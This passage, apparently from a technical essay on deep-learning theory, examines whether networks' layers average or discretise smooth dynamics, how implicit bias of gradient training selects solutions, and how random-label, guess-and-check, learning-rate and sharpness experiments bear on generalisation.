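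They also trained linear maps to predict a deep model's hidden states from a shallow model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. This fits treating k/K as time, and they conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. The sharp drop in contributions halfway through fits less well with a single uniform process. It also differs from the even turns in Pythia, although the models and measurements are not the same.

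Averaging is compatible with some division of labour among layers. In a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, Liu and colleagues corrupted the name of a landmark in a prompt, then restored one hidden state at a time to see where the correct city reappeared. They found that an earlier group of layers retrieves information about the landmark and a later group extracts the city. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers average within such groups, while different groups do different jobs.

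### Averaging and smooth dynamics together

Liu and colleagues conclude that language models probably average over their layers rather than discretise smooth dynamics. The measurements count against a neural ODE with smooth weights, but in Chizat's equation the layers both average and discretise smooth dynamics. Their noise averages out over a short stretch of depth, and the average changes over a longer one.

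Let the change made by layer k of a K-layer network be (f + εₖ)/K, where f is the average velocity, of length 1, and εₖ is independent noise with mean squared length v. The cosine of the angle between neighbouring changes is then about 1/(1 + v), so the angle is 60° for v = 1 and 84° for v = 9. Adding layers makes the path smoother but does not change this angle. The accumulated noise has size √(v/K), which for v = 9 is 0.61 with 24 layers and 0.1 with 900. Nearly perpendicular changes are therefore compatible with a continuous limit, but a model with 24 layers may be far from it.

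The depth exponent does not distinguish the two accounts either. If the loss is quadratic in the sampling error √(D/(KM)), it falls as D/(KM), which is proportional to 1/K when M/D is fixed. The exponent of 3 applies to smooth dynamics without this noise. Finding that deleting one layer does little damage also does not distinguish the accounts, because any account in which each layer contributes about 1/K predicts it.

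Comparing sums of changes over several layers would be more informative. In the model above, the cosine of the angle between the total changes of two adjacent groups of b layers is b/(b + v), as long as f stays nearly constant across them. For v = 9, the angle would fall from 84° between single layers to 60° between groups of nine. If the path were a random walk without a trend, as in a purely stochastic limit, the angle would stay near 90° for groups of any size.

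Swapping layers could show whether the function they share changes with depth. If two neighbouring layers add f(h)/K and g(h)/K, swapping them changes the result only by order 1/K². If the network follows an average equation, swapping distant layers changes the result by order 1/K when f and g differ systematically. If all the middle layers perform the same function, the size of the change should not depend on the distance between the swapped layers, apart from noise.

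A third test would vary the block width M while holding K and D fixed. If sampling error limits the model, doubling M should reduce that error as much as doubling the number of layers. Liu and colleagues' formula has no block-width term, and their angle measurements compare only neighbouring changes, so their results don't show whether language models follow a noisy version of an average equation.

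## Which solution gradient flow selects and what that says about test error

The last premise of the numerical view is that the path of training determines what we want to know about the trained network, including its performance on new data. A large network can usually fit its training examples in many ways, and gradient-based training tends to reach some of these solutions and not others, a tendency called implicit bias. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports a common belief that implicit bias is a key factor in generalisation. For a few simple models, the bias can be derived exactly from the differential equation.

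### The minimum-norm solution

A linear model predicts wᵀx from an input x. Let the rows of the matrix X be the N training inputs, let y be the list of targets, and let the loss be ‖Xw − y‖²/(2N). Gradient flow is then

dw/dt = −Xᵀ(Xw − y)/N.

If the model has more parameters than examples and no training input is a linear combination of the others, infinitely many parameter vectors fit the data exactly.

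The velocity is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the flow starts at zero, w(t) is therefore also such a sum, and it converges to a solution w* with Xw* = y. Any other solution has the form w* + v with Xv = 0. This v is perpendicular to every training input and hence to w*, so

‖w* + v‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖v‖².

Gradient flow from zero therefore reaches the solution with the smallest norm.

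Every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits a single training example with x = (1, 2) and target 5. Gradient flow starting from zero moves in the direction (1, 2) and stops at w = (1, 2), whose norm is 2.24. The solution (5, 0) fits equally well but has norm 5.

Gradient descent doesn't need to follow gradient flow accurately to reach the same solution, because each of its updates is a weighted sum of training inputs. The updates keep this form with mini-batches or momentum, so all these methods reach the same point if they converge. Preconditioning changes that point. For example, if we multiply the first entry of the gradient by 4, the path from zero ends at (2.5, 1.25).

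The test error depends on the true rule as well as the end point. The rules w = (1, 2) and w = (5, 0) both produce the same training example, so gradient flow follows the same path in either case. If the true rule is (1, 2), the trained model is right about every new input. If it is (5, 0), the model predicts 1 for the input (1, 0), where the correct answer is 5.

The norm is also a poor guide to test error when the inputs change. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) computed minimum-norm fits to MNIST using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two images are. On raw pixels, the solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%.

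### Early stopping and ridge regression

Stopping the flow early gives a different solution from running it to convergence. The flow starts from zero, and by time t it has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the distance to the least-squares solution along an eigenvector of the Hessian XᵀX/N with eigenvalue λ. Ridge regression adds a penalty (ρ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, and its solution covers a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the same distance. Both fractions are larger in directions of higher curvature, and setting ρ = 1/t is a natural way to match the two methods.

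| λt | Gradient flow, 1 − e^(−λt) | Ridge, λ/(λ + 1/t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The likeness is only approximate, and no other choice of ρ makes the two columns agree for every λ. But *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* proves that with ρ = 1/t, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most 1.69 times as large for gradient flow as for ridge regression, for every t and any set of inputs. If the true parameters have no preferred direction and each method uses its best setting, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22.

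The paper also gives the expected error itself. Suppose that the targets contain random noise with variance σ², and that b is the true parameter vector's component along one eigenvector. This direction contributes

b²e^(−2λt) + (σ²/(Nλ))(1 − e^(−λt))².

The first term comes from signal that the flow has not yet fitted, and the second from noise that it has. With s = σ²/(Nλ), their sum is smallest when e^(−λt) = s/(b² + s). The best time to stop is therefore λt = 0.69 if s equals b², and λt = 4.6 if s is b²/99. If b is zero, the best time is t = 0, which means not training.

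For this model, we can predict the expected error from the path only if we also know b and σ², which do not appear in the differential equation. In practice, people choose the stopping time by measuring the error on held-out data.

### Maximum margins

In classification, the logistic loss may have no minimum for gradient flow to converge to. If some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its parameters always lowers the loss, so the parameters grow without limit. Only their direction affects which class the model predicts.

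Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches the one that maximises the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. The result holds from any starting point if the learning rate is small enough to guarantee that the loss falls. If we flip the signs of the inputs in one class so that a correct prediction always means wᵀx > 0, the logistic loss of an example is close to e^(−wᵀx) when wᵀx is large. As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary have far larger losses than the rest, so they dominate the gradient and determine its direction.

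Two training examples with inputs (3, 0) and (0, 1) show how slowly gradient flow approaches the maximum-margin direction. With the loss e^(−3w₁) + e^(−w₂), gradient flow from zero has the exact solution w₁ = ⅓ ln(1 + 9t) and w₂ = ln(1 + t). The margin is largest when w₁/w₂ = ⅓.

| Time | Loss | w₁/w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.627 |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.439 |
| 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.386 |
| 10¹² | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.360 |
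| Limit | 0 | 0.333 |

Squaring the training time only halves the remaining error in the ratio. In general, the loss falls as 1/t while the direction converges as 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues suggest this slow convergence is one reason training can keep improving a classifier long after it has fitted every example. It also means a real run may stop far from the maximum margin.

The result depends on the loss and the optimiser. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended it to linear networks of any depth, but showed that it fails for losses that decrease too slowly as the margin grows. They also proved that, for a linear model with the exponential loss, increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks speeds up convergence to a rate of about log(t)/√t. Adaptive methods such as Adam are biased towards different solutions.

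In 2020, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the theory to homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without biases, in which multiplying all the parameters by c > 0 multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Once the loss is low enough, gradient flow approaches directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for the largest possible margin, so the theorem narrows down where training can end without identifying a single solution.

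### The linearised regime

A nonlinear network behaves like a linear model if its parameters barely move during training. Its output is then approximately

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + ∇f(x, w₀)ᵀ(w − w₀),

where w₀ is the starting point and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that this approximation becomes exact for certain infinitely wide networks. They called the dot product ∇f(x, w₀)ᵀ∇f(x′, w₀) the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x.

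Let Θ be the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training examples, and let r be the list of errors on those examples. With squared error, gradient flow gives

dr/dt = −Θr/N,

so the error along each eigenvector of Θ/N shrinks as e^(−λt). By t = 5, the flow has removed 99% of the error along an eigenvector with λ = 1 but only 5% of the error along one with λ = 0.01. For common architectures, the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues tend to be patterns that vary smoothly with the input, so the theory predicts that a network learns broad patterns first and fine detail later.

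The eigenvalues depend on the architecture and the inputs, while the labels determine the initial error along each eigenvector. Labels that follow a broad pattern are quick to fit. Random labels have, on average, equal error along every eigenvector, so fitting them completely takes longer.

For the linearised model, the flow ends at the solution closest to w₀, which is the minimum-norm result again. The kernel stays fixed, so this is the lazy regime that Dey and colleagues' scaling of residual networks is designed to avoid. The linearised model's predictions need not hold for networks that learn new features.

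### The same training method on true and random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on ordinary image datasets and on copies with every label replaced by a random one. They kept the architecture, the optimiser and all its settings the same. The table shows results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
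| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The small version of Inception, a convolutional network, has 1.6 million parameters for 50,000 training images. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Random labels increased the training time only by a small constant factor. When only some of the labels were random, the network still fitted every label, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

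As an argument against the fourth premise, the CIFAR-10 result has three steps:

1. The two runs used the same update rule, network and settings, so their training equations had the same form.
2. Both runs fitted the training set perfectly.
3. Their test accuracies were completely different, so the form of the equation and a perfect fit cannot together determine test accuracy.

The two runs did not follow the same path, because the labels are part of the loss and changing them changes the gradient at every point. A weaker version of the premise could still hold, in which the path depends on the data and some property of the solution it reaches, such as the norm or margin, is informative about test error.

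Predicting test error always requires an assumption about how new data relate to the training data, even when the full path is known. In the one-example case above, the same path led to a perfect model under one true rule and a bad one under another.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why gradient descent's success on true labels can't be due to an inability to reach complex functions. If it could reach only a small class of simple functions, it could not have fit the random labels in the experiment. A preference for simple functions is still possible. The minimum-norm rule, for example, gives a solution with a small norm when one fits the data and a solution with a large norm otherwise.

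The architecture also affects test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted CIFAR-10 without regularisation, using a fixed Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and got a test error of 46%. When they first passed the images through 32,000 random convolutional filters, the error was 17%. The rule for choosing among solutions was the same in both cases, but the convolutional features suited images better.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels learn properties of the input images as well as memorising the labels, which can help or hurt when they later train on new examples.

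### Fitting networks without gradient descent

If most solutions that fit the training data generalise well, the path the optimiser takes hardly affects test error. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested this with guess-and-check, which repeatedly draws all the parameters at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. On small training sets, they reported test accuracy comparable to that of mini-batch gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalise well occupy a larger volume of parameter space than those that generalise poorly.

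The experiment in the slides for *Loss landscape is all you need* used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters, to separate two classes using 2 to 32 training images. Bad solutions exist, because the same network can fit the training images and misclassify 10,000 test images. According to the slides, the comparison groups networks by their loss after rescaling the weights, and gradient descent would do much better without this grouping.

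Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the apparent equality between gradient descent and guess-and-check to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn them uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the network's outputs large. Once such a network fits the data, its loss and gradients are tiny and training almost stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, mini-batch gradient descent reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, gradient descent reached 96.3%. The change did not affect guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer's weights does not alter the predicted classes.

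Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. Wider networks did better under gradient descent and reached larger margins, while the accuracy of random solutions stayed about the same. Greater depth lowered the accuracy of random solutions and did not help gradient descent, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

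Guess-and-check is too slow for larger training sets. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many parameter settings fit the training data at each level of test accuracy. Random sampling from these settings would almost certainly give the most common accuracy. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, and classified images into ten classes. The table gives the results for their basic network on MNIST, with full-batch training by Adam for comparison.

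| Training images | Random solution | Gradient training | Gap in points | Ratio of test errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. One exception is a deeper network on MNIST, whose accuracy gap rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. The conclusion also depends on the measure. In the table, the accuracy gap shrinks as the data grow, but the ratio of the random solutions' error rate to that of the gradient-trained ones rises. For the same network on Fashion-MNIST, both the gap and the ratio fall. The experiments stop at 600 images and use two-valued weights, so they do not show what happens in ordinary large-scale training.

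In 2026 work on larger training sets, cited by Pakman and colleagues, Yang and colleagues estimated how common good and bad solutions are among networks with a low training loss. In many of the models, typical solutions did about as well on new data as those from highly tuned mini-batch gradient descent, or better. In one example, however, the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

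Theory supports part of the volume hypothesis. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a ReLU network of width M and depth K whose parameters are a uniformly random choice among all those that fit N examples. Suppose that a much smaller network, of width m and depth k, can also explain the data. Then, with high probability, the large network's error rate on new inputs is at most of order

mkMK/N,

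up to logarithmic factors. A small network fits inside a large one in an enormous number of ways, because many of the remaining parameters can vary with little effect on the output. Solutions that behave like the small network therefore fill much more of the parameter space than bad solutions do, once there are enough examples. For m = 10, k = 2, M = 1,000 and K = 10, the numerator is 200,000, whereas the large network has about nine million parameters.

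If an adversary corrupts c of the labels, the bound becomes M(mK + c)k/N. When every label is corrupted, c equals N and the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The theory is consistent with the random-label experiment because the same network and selection rule have a useful guarantee only when the data have a simple explanation.

It is still unclear whether random solutions generalise well as width grows. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of weight matrices, the generalisation of guess-and-check falls to chance level as width grows and improves with depth. Peleg and Hein found that width had no clear effect and that depth made generalisation worse, while Pakman and colleagues found that random solutions generalised better in wider networks. These studies use different models and amounts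 of data.

Together, the experiments show that a network can do much better than chance on new data even when it isn't trained with gradients. Gradient training usually finds better solutions when training examples are scarce, but its advantage may be small or absent when they are plentiful.

### Generalisation bounds for neural ODEs

The differential equation in depth leads to a different kind of result, a generalisation bound, which limits the gap between training error and expected error on new data. Many such bounds hold for every model in a class at once, regardless of the training method or the path it took to the parameters.

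*Generalization bounds for neural ordinary differential equations and deep residual networks* (2023) gives what it describes as the first generalization bound for neural ODEs in supervised learning. The bound covers equations whose parameters change with depth and those whose parameters stay constant. By treating a residual network as a discretised equation, the paper also obtains a bound for residual networks that does not grow with the number of layers. This second bound depends on how much the weight matrices differ between successive layers, so it is most useful when the weights change smoothly with depth.

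The most accurate networks in Marion and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments had rough weights, so a bound that relies on smooth weights gives little information about those networks.

The random-label experiment also limits these bounds. If a class contains networks that fit any labelling of the training inputs, a bound that holds for the whole class cannot guarantee a small gap between training and test error, because that gap is large when the labels are random. A useful bound must therefore depend on a quantity that stays small on true labels and grows on random ones. The difference between successive weight matrices could be such a quantity, and the paper illustrates numerically how it relates to generalisation, but the bound does not explain why training would keep it small.

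## Whether finite learning rates improve generalisation

A moderately large learning rate often gives a network that does better on new data than a small one does. Gradient flow cannot explain this, because the learning rate does not appear in its equation. The usual explanation has three steps:

1. Finite steps add a bias that gradient flow lacks.
2. The bias favours parameters with small gradients or low sharpness.
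3. Networks with such parameters generalise better.

Backward error analysis and self-stabilisation support the first two claims in theory. Only experiments can show how strong the bias is in practical training and whether it lowers test error.

### Separating step size from noise

In mini-batch training, a larger learning rate increases both the discretisation error and the effect of the noise. Smith and colleagues separated the two with a variant called n-step SGD, which makes n updates on the same mini-batch, each with learning rate η/n, before moving to the next. To first order in η, these n updates have the same average and the same noise as one ordinary update, so both methods approximate the same SDE. But the gradient-norm penalty is proportional to the learning rate of each update, so it is n times weaker in n-step SGD.

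They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with mini-batches of 32. At the best learning rate for each n, test accuracy fell from 93.5% for ordinary training to 88.8% for n = 16, even though the 16-step version made 16 times as many updates. Accuracy still fell as n increased when they also tuned the number of epochs.

Following each mini-batch's flow more accurately made generalisation worse on this network, and the noise in the SDE cannot explain the difference. The penalty is one possible cause, but higher-order terms and oscillations near the stability limit also depend on the step size, and Smith and colleagues leave open whether these play a role.

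### Gradient norm and test accuracy

Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST with widths from 50 to 1,600 and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. They kept the networks that fitted every training example and compared them at the point in training where each had its highest test accuracy. Networks trained with larger learning rates tended to have smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. ResNet-18 showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10 for learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2.

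This correlation does not show that the small gradients caused the better accuracy, so Barrett and Dherin also added the penalty to the loss explicitly. This raised ResNet-18's test accuracy by more than 12%.

Smith and colleagues made a closer quantitative test. They trained a smaller wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with mini-batches of 32, a constant learning rate and no momentum. Some runs used the ordinary loss, and others added the mini-batch penalty with an adjustable coefficient τ:

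L + (τ/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖²

If the modified loss is right, training at a small learning rate with τ = η should have the same benefit as training at the learning rate η without the explicit penalty. With the learning rate fixed at 1/512, the best τ was 1/64, which was also the best learning rate for the ordinary loss. Adding the penalty also removed the advantage of a large learning rate:

| Loss | Best learning rate for training accuracy | Best learning rate for test accuracy |
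|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/1,024 | 1/64 |
| With the penalty, τ = 1/64 | 1/256 | 1/256 |

The match is good evidence that the penalty captures much of the effect on this network, even though the theory requires mη to be small and here it is about 24. An explicit penalty can also lower the stability limit, so some of the gain could come from lower sharpness instead.

### Full-batch training with a penalty

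If the mini-batch penalty explains the benefit of small batches, full-batch training should match mini-batch training once it includes the penalty. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They changed the full-batch training in stages:

| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
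| Mini-batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training and a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Penalty added and learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Full-batch training ended up as accurate as mini-batch training, but most of the improvement did not come from the penalty. Longer training, the new schedule and clipping, which shortens any update whose gradient is too large, accounted for 18 of the 20 points gained. The first full-batch run was undertrained because it had made only 300 updates.

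After clipping, the training loss was similar to that of mini-batch training, but the error on held-out images was still about 6%, compared with 4% for mini-batch training, so the remaining gap was in generalisation. The penalty alone raised accuracy from 93.85% to 94.70%, and doubling the learning rate helped only when the penalty was present. Adding the same penalty to mini-batch training made no significant difference, as expected if mini-batch training already applies it implicitly.

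The explicit penalty was on the gradients of fixed blocks of images, which is the form that backward error analysis derives for mini-batches. Full-batch gradient descent also implicitly penalises ‖∇L‖², but in the runs without the explicit penalty this was not enough to match mini-batch training.

Random cropping and flipping of the images still added some noise to these runs. To remove it, Geiping and colleagues prepared ten altered copies of every image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, and mini-batch training on the same images reached 95.20%. Random sampling is therefore not necessary for good generalisation on this task, though it achieves it with much less computation.

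### The rescaling objection

Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that one can often change a network's sharpness without changing its predictions, which is a basic difficulty for the claim that flat minima generalise better.

In Barrett and Dherin's two-weight model, which predicts abx for an input x, the minima lie where ab = 1 and have sharpness a² + b². At a = b = 1 the sharpness is 2. If we multiply a by 10 and divide b by 10, the sharpness becomes 100.01, but the model still predicts x. With η = 0.1 the stability limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the first point but not the second, although both have the same test error. The same rescaling is possible in ReLU networks, because multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number does not change the output.

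Barrett and Dherin report that a stronger explicit penalty lowered the test error in this two-weight model, and attribute this to flatter minima. But the prediction depends only on the product ab, which is the same at every minimum. Any difference in test error must therefore come from runs that had not fully converged.

The objection shows that a sharp minimum can generalise well, but not that a flat one can generalise badly. Since a² + b² is never less than 2|ab|, a minimum with sharpness below 2/η must have |ab| below 1/η. In this model, gradient descent therefore cannot settle on a line steeper than 1/η, whatever the individual values of a and b.

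### Sharpness and test error in trained networks

Sharpness could still be a useful predictor if ordinary training never produces the artificially rescaled networks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tested this with a VGG network on CIFAR-10. They trained every run to 99% training accuracy, so differences in test accuracy did not come from some runs fitting the training data less well.

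With mini-batches of 100 images, larger learning rates gave lower sharpness and better test accuracy. With mini-batches of 5,000, larger learning rates still lowered the sharpness, which stayed close to 2/η, but test accuracy stopped improving beyond some point. Some small-batch networks were much more accurate than large-batch networks with about the same sharpness.

Kaur and colleagues also raised the learning rate η from 0.005 to 0.025 and the batch size B from 100 to 500 together. Sharpness fell, but test accuracy stayed about the same. The main part of the mini-batch penalty is proportional to η/B, which did not change, so the penalty fits this result better than sharpness does. It also fits the large-batch result, since it almost vanishes when B is large.

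Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method designed to lower the highest loss within a small distance of the current parameters. It reduced sharpness with both small and large batches, but improved test accuracy only with small ones. With large batches, test accuracy sometimes fell. The success of SAM is therefore weak evidence that low sharpness itself improves generalisation.

The top Hessian eigenvalue may be the wrong measure of sharpness. Adaptive sharpness avoids the rescaling objection by limiting each weight's movement in proportion to its size. For the two-weight model, this means multiplying each Hessian entry by the sizes of the two corresponding weights. The largest eigenvalue is then 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

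Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, measured adaptive sharpness in 56 Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet. Its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative, both on ordinary test images and on images from different sources. Where the correlation was negative, sharper networks tended to make fewer errors.

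In their experiments, sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate than to generalisation, and a larger learning rate could accompany either better or worse generalisation. The 56 networks also differed in data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, all of which can affect test error directly. Lowering sharpness with everything else fixed might still improve generalisation, but sharpness is a poor criterion for choosing between networks trained with different settings.

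### Solutions that are stable at a given learning rate

For small networks, theory can say exactly what a limit on sharpness implies about the learned function. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, consider two-layer networks with one input, one output and squared error. Such a network computes a line with kinks. Let V be the sum of the changes in slope at all the kinks, ignoring their signs, with more weight on kinks in the middle of the data than on those near the edges. If the loss L is twice differentiable at the parameters in question, then

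V ≤ S/2 − ½ + R√(2L),

where S is the sharpness and the training inputs lie between −R and R, with R at least 1. At a solution that is stable for gradient descent, S is at most 2/η, so the first term is at most 1/η.

The reason is similar to the one for the slope limit in the two-weight model. A large change of slope needs large weights, which make the output sensitive to small changes in the parameters and so raise the curvature of the loss. Rescaling can raise the sharpness but cannot bring it below the bound.

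When the labels contain random errors, a function that passes through every label has to bend sharply at many of the examples. For N evenly spaced inputs, this requires a sharpness of at least order N². The result therefore implies that gradient descent with a fixed learning rate cannot settle on a perfect fit once N is large enough, no matter how wide the network is. This restriction does not apply to gradient flow.

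Qiao and colleagues also prove that stable solutions can recover the true function with a mean squared error of order N^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors. This is close to the best possible rate, whereas networks in the linearised regime cannot do better than N^(−2/3) in the worst case. The theorem assumes that the weights are bounded, that the true function is not too rough and that training reaches a loss below that of the true function. It applies only to the interior of the data range, which can be the middle two-thirds for uniformly distributed inputs. Larger learning rates help only up to a point, because a very large learning rate rules out functions that bend as much as the true function.

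The guarantee becomes much weaker as the input dimension grows. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions. The gap between training and test error still goes to zero for all stable solutions as the number of training examples N grows, but in the worst case it shrinks no faster than N^(−2/(d+1)). At that rate, halving the gap takes 32 times as much data for d = 9 and about 10¹⁵ times for d = 99. For solutions with small weights, which weight decay favours, the gap shrinks as N^(−1/4) for any d, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

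Stable solutions can overfit in high dimensions because sharpness is a property of the average loss. A unit that is active on only a few examples adds little to that average, even if its weights are large. A high-dimensional ball has exponentially many directions in which a plane can cut off a small cap containing few examples, so a network can use many such units to fit noise. The paper calls this "neural shattering".

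In one experiment, a network with ten inputs was trained on 512 noisy examples. With a learning rate of η = 0.9 and no weight decay, the sharpness oscillated around 2/η, but the network learned the noise: its mean squared distance from the true function was 1.105, about the variance of the noise. With η = 0.01 and weight decay, the distance was 0.055. Because the runs differ in both settings, comparing them does not isolate the effect of either, but the first run shows that training at the edge of stability does not by itself prevent overfitting.

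Real data rarely fill a high-dimensional ball evenly. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) proves a better bound for inputs that lie in a few flat pieces of dimension q. For such inputs, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as about N^(−1/(2q+4)), and this exponent does not depend on the number of input coordinates.

Inputs on the surface of a sphere are the opposite extreme. A plane can separate any one of them from all the others, so a network can give each example its own unit. For any labels between −1 and 1, including random ones, some network of width at most N fits them perfectly with a sharpness of at most 1 + 3/N. That solution is stable at almost any learning rate below 2.

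Experiments with 50 inputs and noisy labels are consistent with the theorems. After the same training procedure, the mean squared error relative to the true function was 1.02 for inputs on a sphere, close to the noise variance of 1, and 0.07 for inputs on 20 lines. In another test with 30,000 examples, gradient descent quickly fitted noisy labels on random Gaussian inputs, but took tens of thousands of updates to begin overfitting on MNIST images. The same limit on sharpness can therefore prevent memorisation on one dataset and allow it on another. The theorems cover only two-layer networks, and nobody has extended the bounds to the deep networks used in the image experiments.

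### When a model sees its data once

All the image experiments above reused their training data many times. Smith and colleagues trained their networks on each CIFAR-10 image up to 6,400 times. A network can then fit its training set almost perfectly, and the test error depends on which of the many good fits it reaches.

Language models train on most of their pretraining data only once. The loss on a new mini-batch, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh text from the same source. This leaves almost no gap between training and test loss for an implicit penalty to reduce. The learning rate still affects the test loss, mainly by changing how fast training proceeds and how much noise remains at the end.

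A one-parameter example shows how such an effect can look like better generalisation. Let the expected loss be ½x², start at x = 1 and use new examples at every update, with a gradient noise variance of 0.01. The table gives the expected loss:

| Learning rate | After 100 updates | After 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.067 | 0.000025 |
| 0.1 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 |

After 100 updates, the larger learning rate gives a test loss about 250 times lower than the smaller one, because it has made more progress. After 1,000 updates, its test loss is ten times higher, because it leaves more noise in x. Neither result involves overfitting or a choice between minima, since there is only one minimum.

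For pretraining, effects on speed therefore matter more than effects on test error at equal training loss. Effects at equal training loss could still matter, because models with the same pretraining loss can differ on other tasks, and the path of training may influence which model results. It is also unclear how far the theory of stable solutions applies, since whether language-model pretraining typically reaches the edge of stability is still a research question. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites a workshop paper on this question.

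Fine-tuning is closer to the image experiments because it often repeats a small dataset several times, so generalisation at equal training loss matters again. But sharpness does not reliably predict it. Andriushchenko and colleagues found no consistent link between low sharpness and good performance on new data in a study that included fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT and the image-text model CLIP.
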